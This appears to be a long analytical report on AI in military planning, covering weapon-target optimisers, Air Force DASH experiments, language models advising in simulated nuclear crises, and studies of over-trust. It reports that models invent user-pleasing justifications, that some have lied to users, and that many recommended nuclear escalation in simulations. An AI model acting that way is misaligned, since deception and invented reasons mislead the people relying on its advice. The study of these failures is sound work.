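Suppose a coalition convoy has to pass an enemy-held island at dawn, and the commander wants the island's radar disabled by then without damage to the fishing harbour beside it. Officers call this statement of aims and limits the commander's intent. The software needs this intent as well as data on the available aircraft, weapons, jammers and fuel, and on how likely each weapon is to defeat this kind of radar.

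*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes how the US Air Force divides the work of generating options into three functions. One tool recommends what forces could do to a target, such as bombing or jamming a radar. Another ranks the weapons or units best suited to each action. A third adds the support that each match needs, such as a tanker and an escort for a bomber.

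The software also has to check the options against constraints and discard any plan in which the bomber runs out of fuel, arrives after dawn or crosses a neutral country's airspace. It then scores the remaining plans for risk, time and cost, and ranks them.

The software can check only the constraints that someone has entered in a usable form. If the commander's text mentions the harbour but nobody has marked it as a protected area in the data, a plan that destroys it can pass every check. The order of the list also depends on how someone weighted risk against time, which the commander may never have discussed.

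### Language models and optimisers

Developers use two very different kinds of software to draft plans and allocate resources. One is the language model, which can read the commander's intent, even where it is vague, and write a plan in ordinary English. It will attempt almost any task, but it may assign a tanker that does not exist. Probasco and colleagues write that language models also make up reasons for their recommendations, and that these reasons tend to fit what the user expects. According to research they cite, such explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, so asking the model for an explanation is a weak check. An article in Foreign Policy (2026) warns that these models are also vulnerable to hacking and manipulation, and that some have lied to their own users. Researchers have also studied whether language models would escalate simulated crises.

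An optimiser searches possible assignments for the one that scores best on a formula. It can assign only what is on its list, so it cannot invent a tanker. Because it cannot read the commander's text, someone has to turn her wishes into numbers. A language model could do that and pass the numbers to the optimiser, which would avoid some invented facts. However, if the model misread the text, the wrong numbers would look as exact as the others in the calculation.

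Thunderforge is the Pentagon's best-known project of this kind. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for the project, which includes software from Anduril and Microsoft (DefenseScoop, 2025). The system combines language models with simulations and wargames. It is intended for campaign development, strategic assessment and allocating resources across a theatre of war (Defense One, 2025). The first users were the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, and the Indo-Pacific command planned to use it that summer in an annual exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

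By October 2026 Scale AI was advertising a 36 per cent cut in planning time in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, attributes the figure to tests by an unnamed "leading defense research organization", in which planning teams did work at least as good as that of control groups. No published study supports the vendor's claim. The figure is still believable, because it seems to cover the time people spent reading and arguing as well as the time the software took.

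### Three interceptors and two missiles

Weapon–target assignment is a standard problem for optimisers. In a hypothetical example, an air-defence battery has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 probability of destroying the missile it is fired at. Two missiles are approaching, one heading for an airbase that the staff have valued at 10 and the other for a port they have valued at 6. The missiles are the targets, and each has the value of the place it threatens.

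The optimiser has to minimise the expected loss:

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that interceptor i destroys it. xᵢⱼ is 1 if the plan sends interceptor i at target j and 0 otherwise, and each interceptor can go to only one target. The product is the chance that every interceptor sent at a target misses. The formula multiplies this chance by the target's value to get the expected loss, then adds up the losses for all targets.

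With two interceptors on the first missile and one on the second, the expected loss is 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.7. No other plan does better:

| Interceptors on first missile | Interceptors on second missile | Expected loss if the airbase is worth 10 | Expected loss if the airbase is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6.27 | 6.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.70 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.54 | 1.44 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.16 | 3.16 |

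Now suppose most of the aircraft left the base last night, so it is really worth 3, but nobody has updated the database. The optimiser still assigns two interceptors to defend it, leaving an expected loss of 2.07 when 1.44 was possible. The optimiser gives no warning, because its arithmetic is correct, and the screen shows this as the best plan.

The staff do not need exact values, though. The same plan is best whenever the airbase is worth between 6 and about 67, so an error matters here mainly if it reverses which place is worth more. Software could calculate this range and show the commander that the plan remains best as long as the base matters more than the port. She could judge that statement much more easily than a score of 2.7.

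The formula also assumes that interceptors miss independently. If both interceptors sent at the first missile have the same fault, the second adds nothing. In the extreme case, where they always hit or miss together, the expected loss is 4.8 instead of 2.7. Treating them as independent is much the same error as counting one radar report twice.

Probasco and colleagues class weapon–target assignment as a narrow, physics-based model that engineers can test. They cite a review which found that few other combat models have ever been adequately validated. Range tests can measure the probability that a weapon destroys a target, but the value assigned to each target is a matter of opinion.

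### The DASH experiments

The most informative public tests of such software come from the US Air Force's DASH series (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the summer of 2025, six companies and one team of military programmers had two weeks to build tools for DASH-2 that choose a weapon for a target that has already been identified.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the programme, said that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in speed at about 400 times. This matches Claude's figures if speed is measured per option, since the software took about 0.8 seconds for each and the operators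 took 320. None of these figures includes the time a person needs to read the options.

Reviewing AI-generated solutions could take far longer than producing them. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, an officer would need almost 17 hours to review one company's output. In practice, she would see only the top of the list, so the software's ranking would largely determine her choice.

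Some of the plans were also unusable. The general gave the example of software proposing an infrared-guided weapon when cloud would block its sensor. The official account still describes the software's accuracy as on par with that of human operators, whose plans were not all good either. One change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Before that change, an officer who relied on the tool would have received a bad recommendation about three times in ten.

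The weather error may have occurred because the program could not check a plan against weather that was only announced to participants. Henley explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced it by hand, for example by telling participants that an airfield had closed.

### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

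In DASH-3, in September 2025, American, British and Canadian personnel tackled a wider range of problems. They planned airstrikes and found new bases for aircraft whose own base had been damaged, and they also had to investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled Navy ship. The judges considered 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the humans' plans. The humans typically took about 19 minutes, and the software took less than one.

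Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar tasks and put the participants under stress. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They normally worked with classified systems and real performance data, but in the experiment they had only unclassified approximations.

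Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers. People forgot or misremembered some of it. The company with the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages in its copy so that the software could use them. Generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps that the programme counts towards an executable plan. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

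The comparison also favors the tools because the Air Force published the viability score of only the best one. It did not say how many plans there were. A fairer test would compare a typical tool, using data that had not been cleaned up, with a staff doing its usual job. I expect the gap would be much smaller.

But in real wars, tired people also face unfamiliar problems, and a staff that gets half its plans wrong needs help. The tool helps most when its users know little about the problem, which is also when they are least able to recognise its bad plans. A lieutenant in the experiment, Ashley Nguyen, said that some of the tools' output was about 80 per cent of a solution and that this had increased her trust. Her trust may have been well calibrated, but the published results do not include how often participants noticed the missing 20 per cent, which one would need to know to judge.

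Although three nations took part in DASH-3, it provides limited evidence about coalitions. The organisers kept the classification level low so that allies could take part, which let everyone work from the same data. In a real headquarters, a British officer might see a recommendation based on a report that only Americans are allowed to read.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three functions: recommending an action, matching a weapon and building a course of action. Captain Adam Sochia reported that his team could now complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take, which was up to an hour. Ohlund saw the same trend towards faster decisions, though analysis of the results was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared. Four allied nations watched this time but did not take part. Linking tools can compound their errors. If three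 tools are each right nine times in ten and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time.

Another DASH event followed in July, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no viability rate for it. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which are closer to what commanders face. Such problems are also harder to score, because the judges first have to agree on what a good plan looks like.

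### Ammunition, aircraft and missing data

In the CSET study *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) argue that software could do as much for supply and scheduling as MSS did for artillery targeting. Their two case studies describe systems that do not yet exist, so the benefits are forecasts.

The first concerns ammunition. If MSS helps artillery units fire faster, they also run out of shells faster. Staff have to forecast what each unit will need, find out what it has left, prepare an order and plan the delivery. The reports on remaining stock have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and staff still do much of the work by voice, email and spreadsheet.

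MSS already contains the planned targets and could use them to forecast demand. With live data on stocks, trucks and roads, it could always have an order ready for a commander to review and send. It could then plan deliveries much as UPS or Amazon does. The military was already experimenting with software for moving supplies. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technologists working beside staff at US Transportation Command built prototypes of dozens of apps during the Iran war of 2026.

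The second case is the air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process a headquarters uses to plan each day's flights. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War. One of the two researchers saw it repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks in Iraq in 2003, when targets that had suddenly become urgent had to wait three or four days.

| Hours before the day of flying | What the staff do | What software could do |
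|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's guidance into objectives | The study leaves this stage aside |
| 60 to 36 | Choose targets and rank them | Keep one current list instead of many spreadsheets and slides |
| 48 to 18 | Choose weapons, then allocate aircraft, crews and tankers | Gather the facts for choosing weapons; do most of the allocation |
| 18 to 12 | Write the detailed orders | Draft the orders, with a version for each ally |

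The largest time saving would come from allocation. Adding one urgent target may take an aircraft from another mission, which then changes the refuelling plan and, in turn, other parts of the schedule. An optimiser could work through these changes in minutes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think this stage, including human review, might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18, although the estimate of the current time draws on a 2005 dissertation. They would leave weapon choice and detailed mission planning to experienced people.

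A single list could also prevent strikes on protected sites, which may happen if one headquarters moves a site to the no-strike list while another works from yesterday's spreadsheet. But everyone who uses a single list will also share any out-of-date entry on it, and stale data became a serious issue in the Iran war.

Language models have a narrow role in this scheme. They could write aircrews' instructions and apply the release rules to prepare versions for partner nations. This would relieve the disclosure officers who used to clear them by hand. But a model that removed too much could leave an allied crew without a warning it needed, so someone would have to compare the versions.

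The main obstacle is getting data about the military's own forces. Suppose a target requires four missiles, and a squadron has two free pilots and two aircraft that can each carry two missiles. The optimiser will assign them unless its data includes the fact that one pilot is not qualified to use that missile. That information may be only in the squadron's files, and the people who keep such files often worry that outsiders will misread them.

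The comparison with parcel companies is helpful for the mathematics but too optimistic, because delivery vans don't face an enemy who can learn a regular route and ambush them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco accept that planning for contested roads needs further work. A very efficient schedule may also leave few spare tankers, so a commander who expects losses might prefer a less efficient one.

### Whose priorities?

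Suppose the airbase in the interceptor example is American and the port belongs to the host nation. American staff valued the base at 10, but the host government would have valued it at 3. The optimiser assigns two interceptors to defend the base. The host nation's officer sees the recommended plan on his screen, with no sign that it contains a judgement about his country's port, and he may not object.

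Human staffs have always built such priorities into their plans, often without writing them down. A number at least gives the host's officer something to dispute, and software can treat a national caveat as a constraint that no plan may break. This holds as long as the allies can see the numbers. The software could also run the calculation with each ally's values. Both sets of values would have produced the same plan if the host had valued the base at 7, but at 3 the plans differ, and the commander would know that she had a political disagreement to settle before the missiles arrived.

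Governments may not cooperate, because few would want a record showing that they value their own base above an ally's port. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) recommends that allies align their targeting policies, procedures and systems to reduce friction and avoid redundant strikes. That would help them exchange plans, but they would still have to decide how much the port is worth.

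Allies can also agree on the wrong measure. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) recalls that American leaders in Vietnam judged progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated their counts to please their superiors, and the figure gave little indication of the enemy's will to continue. In a later study, only 2 per cent of American commanders considered it an effective measure. An optimiser set to maximise the body count would have pursued it more efficiently than any staff. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, wants commanders to treat metrics as one input among several.

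### Fewer choices and less practice

Ohlund wants computers to consider every possible effect and give commanders the "highest quality menu of decisions". Critics can reply that whoever decides what goes on the menu limits the commander's choices. For example, a tool built to match weapons to targets will not suggest calling the neighbouring country or waiting an hour.

In DASH-2, however, the software offered ten options and the operators offered three. Ohlund also argues that exploring many plans and executing only some keeps options open, but that depends on how much the plans differ. Ten routes for the same bomber would offer less choice than three human plans for a strike, a jamming mission and a delay. Developers could require the software to list different kinds of action, including doing nothing. Staff could also sketch their own plan before looking at the software's, although this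 would use up some of the time saved.

The loss of planning skill is harder to assess. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite research in which people who handed more thinking to AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. This is a correlation, so people who think less critically may hand more of their thinking to AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also fear that commanders will cut planning time and staff, which would leave a headquarters less able to cope when the software fails.

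They reply that planners now spend much of their time on work that teaches them little. People at almost every command they visited joked that Microsoft Office was the military's main weapon system. If software kept the spreadsheets in order, planners could spend more time on the missions themselves. I find this persuasive for copying figures between files, but less so for allocating resources. An officer who has moved the tankers around by hand knows which mission will collapse if one breaks down, and she may need that knowledge when the network is jammed. Exercise organisers could test this by switching the software off halfway through and asking the staff to change the plan. No published experiment seems to have done so with military planners.

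## 2024 to 2026: Language models as advisers in simulated crises

The judges in the DASH experiments could tell whether a plan to jam a radar would work, but they would have found it much harder to score advice on whether to attack the radar at all, or to negotiate with its owner first. Officials may well put such questions to language models, which answer them readily. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a hypothetical staff officer at the US headquarters for Europe who gives a model reports of Russian troop movements and asks how to deter an attack.

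If the government sends a brigade to the border on the model's advice and no attack follows, the brigade may have deterred Russia, or Russia may never have planned to attack. If Russia does attack, the brigade may have been too small, or its arrival may have provoked the attack. The government sees only what followed the option it chose, and it faces too few such crises to learn how often the model is right. Its aims are also political, so people who agree on what happened may disagree about whether it was a success. A rival government may also change its plans when it sees the brigade move, whereas calculating a missile's range does not change the range.

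With so little feedback, an official may have to judge the advice mostly by how well it is argued, and language models are good at writing arguments. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play rival leaders in nuclear crises. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to winning with one turn left, and it wrote of its opponent, GPT-5.2, that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude's sentence would have looked normal in any intelligence assessment, and the mistake became clear only with GPT-5.2's next move.

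Forecasts are the part of strategic advice that a staff can check. Each turn, the models Payne tested predicted their opponent's next action on a scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Depending on the model, 51 to 66 per cent of predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move.

### The main experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model play all eight countries in a simulated world for 14 days. Each country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting scenarios (calm, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. All five models escalated at first, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, was the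 worst. People in similar wargames tend to be more cautious. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models learned from scholarship that covers escalation more than de-escalation, but they did not test this.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. According to Payne, the models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

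*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), a CSIS study, tested seven models on 400 scenarios using short multiple-choice questions instead of a long game. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B chose the most escalatory responses. The models often recommended more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in a second CSIS benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, but both the questions and the models had changed, so the cause is unclear. The eight newer models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 10 per cent of escalation answers when advising the United States, the lowest rate for any country, and in 31 per cent when advising North Korea. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats, and no model recommended actual nuclear use more than 2 per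 cent of the time. However, when the researchers put the same escalation question to a model five times, all five answers matched in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

CSIS built this benchmark with Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it supplies the Pentagon's Thunderforge planning software. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) states that AI should not make nuclear decisions. The researchers released the questions and all the answers, so outsiders can check the results.

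Payne's games were far more violent. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2. The 30 available actions included eight concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, but no model chose any of them. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes escalated a player's action at random to simulate accidents.

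In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) cast nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed state whose opponent could not retaliate. In one version, the state was already winning and had no need to launch. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still recommended a launch in every English run, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had replaced all of their models in these experiments with newer ones:

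| Experiment | Models | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 | 10 runs per model and opening |
| *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* | Seven, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 66,000 answers |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns |
| Touchent | Nine, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 3.1 | 30 runs per model, scenario and language |
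| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 380,000 answers |

There is much less evidence about current models. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test on a personal website, asked models whether to launch a strike that would save 1,000 of their own civilians but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so even models released under the same name can differ.

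### How much the game determines the result

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game, so a concession usually meant losing ground. The scenarios also pushed the models to act. According to one, success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy could strike. Payne calls the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but these rules make it less puzzling.

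League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game in which two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute and the models set their own goals. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the designers told the side with the new weapons to resolve the dispute on its own terms. Each version was run only a few times, and the players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so League and Dawson cannot say which difference from Payne's design mattered.

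The rules are only part of the explanation, because models behaved differently under the same rules. In Payne's scenario about alliance credibility, two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 also escalated further under deadlines, with its median peak rising from 175 points in open-ended games to 900 in games with a time limit.

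Users can also change the results through the prompt or the model's settings. Elbaum and Panter repeated the calm version of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Nearly eliminating the randomness of its output reduced the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

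That conclusion goes too far. A model that escalates less when asked to de-escalate is following instructions, which does not show that its advice has improved. An official who wanted support for a strike could presumably steer it toward escalation. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the game did not measure whether countries achieved their other objectives, and in some crises backing down could be the worse choice.

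The scoring can also obscure severe escalation. In Rivera and colleagues' system, a peace initiative scores −2 and a nuclear attack scores 60, so a country that launched 30 peace initiatives and one nuclear attack would average zero, the same as a country that did nothing.

A simulated crisis also needs an adjudicator to decide what each move leads to. In Rivera and colleagues' game, a language model did this at the end of each day. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that models then determine both what a country attempts and what happens as a result, so the account of events can itself drive escalation. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) cites older advice from Downes-Martin, a specialist in human wargames, to treat adjudicators as players and analyse their behaviour in the same way.

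### Playing a leader and advising one

A model playing a head of state has to act, but a good adviser can set out several options, ask for more intelligence or admit that the evidence is too thin. Few of these experiments allowed that. Touchent's advisers had to choose one number from 0 to 10. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) told the model that it was a think-tank analyst, then had it make decisions for five governments. Jensen and colleagues asked for recommendations, but the options they offered did not include consulting allies or seeking more information.

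GPT-5.2 took part in three of the studies, and its behaviour depended so heavily on the setting that any one result would have been a poor guide to the other two. Playing a leader in Payne's games, it used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. As Touchent's adviser, it recommended a launch in at least 93 per cent of runs in every scenario and language. When answering Jensen and colleagues' questions, it recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. These rates are not directly comparable, because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and Touchent designed his scenarios so that launching was always the winning move.

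Real leaders also hear from more than one adviser. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) notes that anyone simulating an advisory group must specify whose views the leader hears and who makes the final decision. No human leader received the models' advice in these experiments, so the results show what models might recommend but not whether a government would follow it. Other researchers have tested how people respond to machine advice.

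### Can models improve a staff's thinking?

Supporters hope that models will suggest things a staff would miss. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) suggests that AI players may avoid the habits of thought that officers acquire over decades. However, in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) fear that AI will amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information during a crisis.

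Jensen and colleagues' results give the optimists modest support. The researchers repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" added and asked what the model would recommend instead. The models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. In arms control, all 14 such answers proposed cooperating on conditions, which the original choices, "cooperate" and "do not cooperate", had left out. A minister would want to hear that option. But most of the 40 alternatives combined or qualified the listed options, and at least one of the two expert reviewers matched 28 of the 40 to the model's usual answer.

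Models may be more useful for criticising a plan than for choosing one. In one of Payne's games, Gemini's output included a warning that its opponent's empty threats "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but it forecast only a nuclear threat. The game ended in all-out nuclear war that turn. A human staff could have taken the warning seriously and ignored the forecast, but they might also have received 20 other plausible warnings, which would have made this one harder to pick out.

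A fair test would give the same crisis to staffs with and without a language model, and ask independent judges how many worthwhile options each staff considered. Nobody seems to have published such a test for strategic crises. Jensen and colleagues list research on people working with models as future work.

### When allies consult different models

Suppose three allies face the crisis in Touchent's game when they are already winning and their opponent can neither win nor retaliate. The American staff consults GPT-5.2 in English, the British staff Claude Opus 4.6 in English, and the French staff Mistral Large 3 in French. At the rates Touchent measured, GPT-5.2 would always recommend a launch, Mistral Large 3 would do so 97 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 never would. A majority of the three models would therefore almost always recommend destroying the opposing country.

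The allies would learn more by asking why the models' answers differ. Touchent told the models in his prompt that their leaders expected them to win, and he did not mention civilians. In the answers he quotes, those in favour of a launch give the reason that it removes the last uncertainty, while some of those against it describe it as unnecessary or immoral. The allies may therefore agree on the facts but differ about what they are trying to achieve, which is a question for their governments to settle.

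Allies can also get different advice from the same model when they use it in different languages. In this scenario, Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended a launch in 53 per cent of English runs, 100 per cent of French runs and 13 per cent of Japanese runs. An American officer using English and a French officer using French would receive opposite recommendations almost half the time. Translation is probably not the only cause. With an English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs when Touchent told it to reason in English and 37 per cent when he told it to reason in Japanese.

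How each ally describes a crisis also affects the model's advice. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) reports on 3,604 games about US pressure on Denmark over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination returned escalation to near its usual level. American and Danish officials would probably describe such a dispute very differently, and each might mistake the model's answer for a neutral opinion.

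### When allies share a model's mistakes

If all three allies use the same model and it gives them the same answer, their agreement is no extra evidence that the answer is right. Suppose each ally asks a yes-or-no question, and its adviser is wrong 20 per cent of the time. In the second row below, the shared model always gives all three the same answer. In the third, the model misinterprets one crisis in five and then gives each ally the wrong answer 90 per cent of the time, but it is always right in the other crises.

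| Advisers | All three are wrong | Unanimous advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| Same model, identical answers | 20% | 80% |
| Same model, answers vary | 15% | 85% |

A commander who assumes that the allies' judgments are independent will be far too confident. The mistake is similar to that of the headquarters that counted one radar report twice, but here the allies share a way of reasoning and may have no report in common.

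Asking the model again does not solve the problem, because it can give the same wrong answer each time. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, Gemini gave the most consistent answers and recommended nuclear use most often. Buying models from different companies may not be enough either, since the four models that always recommended a launch in Touchent's English test came from American, French and Chinese developers.

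The allies could investigate the disagreement by exchanging prompts. If the British model gives the American answer to the American prompt, the disagreement came from how the two staffs described the crisis. If it does not, the models themselves probably differ. Each staff should run both prompts several times and swap the countries' names, as Fitoussi did. As with battle plans, at least one staff could write its own answer before consulting the model, so that the coalition has one opinion the software did not shape. However, the prompts may contain intelligence that one ally cannot share with the others.

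## 2022 to 2026: Experiments on whether people over-trust military AI

No one in the crisis games could refuse the language models' advice, so the games couldn't show whether people over-trust it. Testing whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice requires an experiment in which the machine is sometimes wrong and the researchers know when. Most earlier experiments of this kind put pilots or students in flight simulators, but since 2022 researchers have run several with military tasks. The results are less alarming than the testimony from Gaza, though some of the experiments measure something other than over-trust.

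### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten real ones. In most rounds, a "team member", either an algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The instructions said that the team member had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing, and the researchers randomly chose whether its opinion would be right.

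Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, based on familiarity, experience and a short quiz. After advice from the algorithm, people with the least background changed their answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know more have learned where it fails.

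The curve shows how often people changed their minds, but not how often the algorithm misled them, because a change could either correct a mistake or cause one. Participants who had done badly during practice provide better evidence. Among those with little AI background, only about half of the changes that affected accuracy were corrections, which is no better than chance, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most AI background.

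The curve is also less certain at its right-hand end, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to 0.86. The quiz was so hard that only 25 people answered both questions correctly. The study did not randomly assign people to learn about AI, so the curve cannot show what effect a course would have. If people do move along the curve as they learn, a short course could make a complete novice rely on AI more. That would be a concern for the Army's eight-hour Maven course, although learning to operate one system is different from reading about AI in the news.

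Participants who had done well in practice followed the algorithm less often than those who had done badly, as one would hope. But participants followed the well-tested human analyst about 24 per cent of the time regardless of how well they had done. The officer on *Vincennes* who relied on a colleague instead of the altitude readout may have had a common weakness.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers only the easier rounds in which an algorithm gave the advice, because the harder rounds hid one of the aircraft's identifying features, so participants could not check the advice.

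| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| The same, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Adjusted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right advice | 229 | 718 |
| The same, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two pairs of figures for wrong advice differ mainly because they have different denominators. The algorithm was right in about half of the trials, so it could mislead participants only in the other half. The cadets' 20 errors are 3.9 per cent of all 516 trials, but about 8 per cent of the roughly 258 trials with wrong advice. For the published figures of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, the researchers also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. The 8.3 per cent figure is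 the better measure of how often a cadet will accept a bad label. On either measure, the cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues call the last two rows algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This is probably a misreading of the data. If half of the trials had right advice, the cadets failed to switch in 229 out of about 258, or 89 per cent. It is more likely that many had already given the right answer than that they distrusted the algorithm that much. The paper describes the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials suggests that it also included advice that agreed. If 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, and an algorithm advised in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 524 trials in total, almost exactly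 the number analysed.

A rough correction for how often each group was already right changes the result. During practice, the cadets answered correctly 77 per cent of the time and the civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the easy rounds were as accurate, correct advice contradicted the cadets about 59 times, and they accepted it 29 times, or about half. It contradicted the civilians about 382 times, and they accepted it 78 times, or about a fifth. The cadets would then have been better at using good advice as well as at resisting bad advice. These figures are only indicative because time pressure may have lowered everyone's accuracy, but the researchers could calculate the true ones from their data.

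The researchers suggest that military education and familiarity with AI explain the cadets' advantage, but accept that they cannot prove it. Kahn has argued elsewhere that armed forces could manage such risks better than companies because they control how their users train. However, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice in the adjusted analysis. Other differences, such as the cadets' motivation or practice at careful identification, may have mattered. The civilians did barely better than chance during practice, so many of them had good reason to want help. They also took the survey three years before the cadets, when ChatGPT had not yet made plausible machine errors familiar to the public.

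The cadets followed advice in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made almost no difference to them. The civilians hardly reacted to the description. The "tested" adviser was in fact no more accurate than the other one, and the cadets got no feedback that could have revealed this. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. It was a sensible use of what the cadets knew, but they had calibrated their trust to a claim about the system. An officer using an ally's software can do no more than that if nobody shares the test results.

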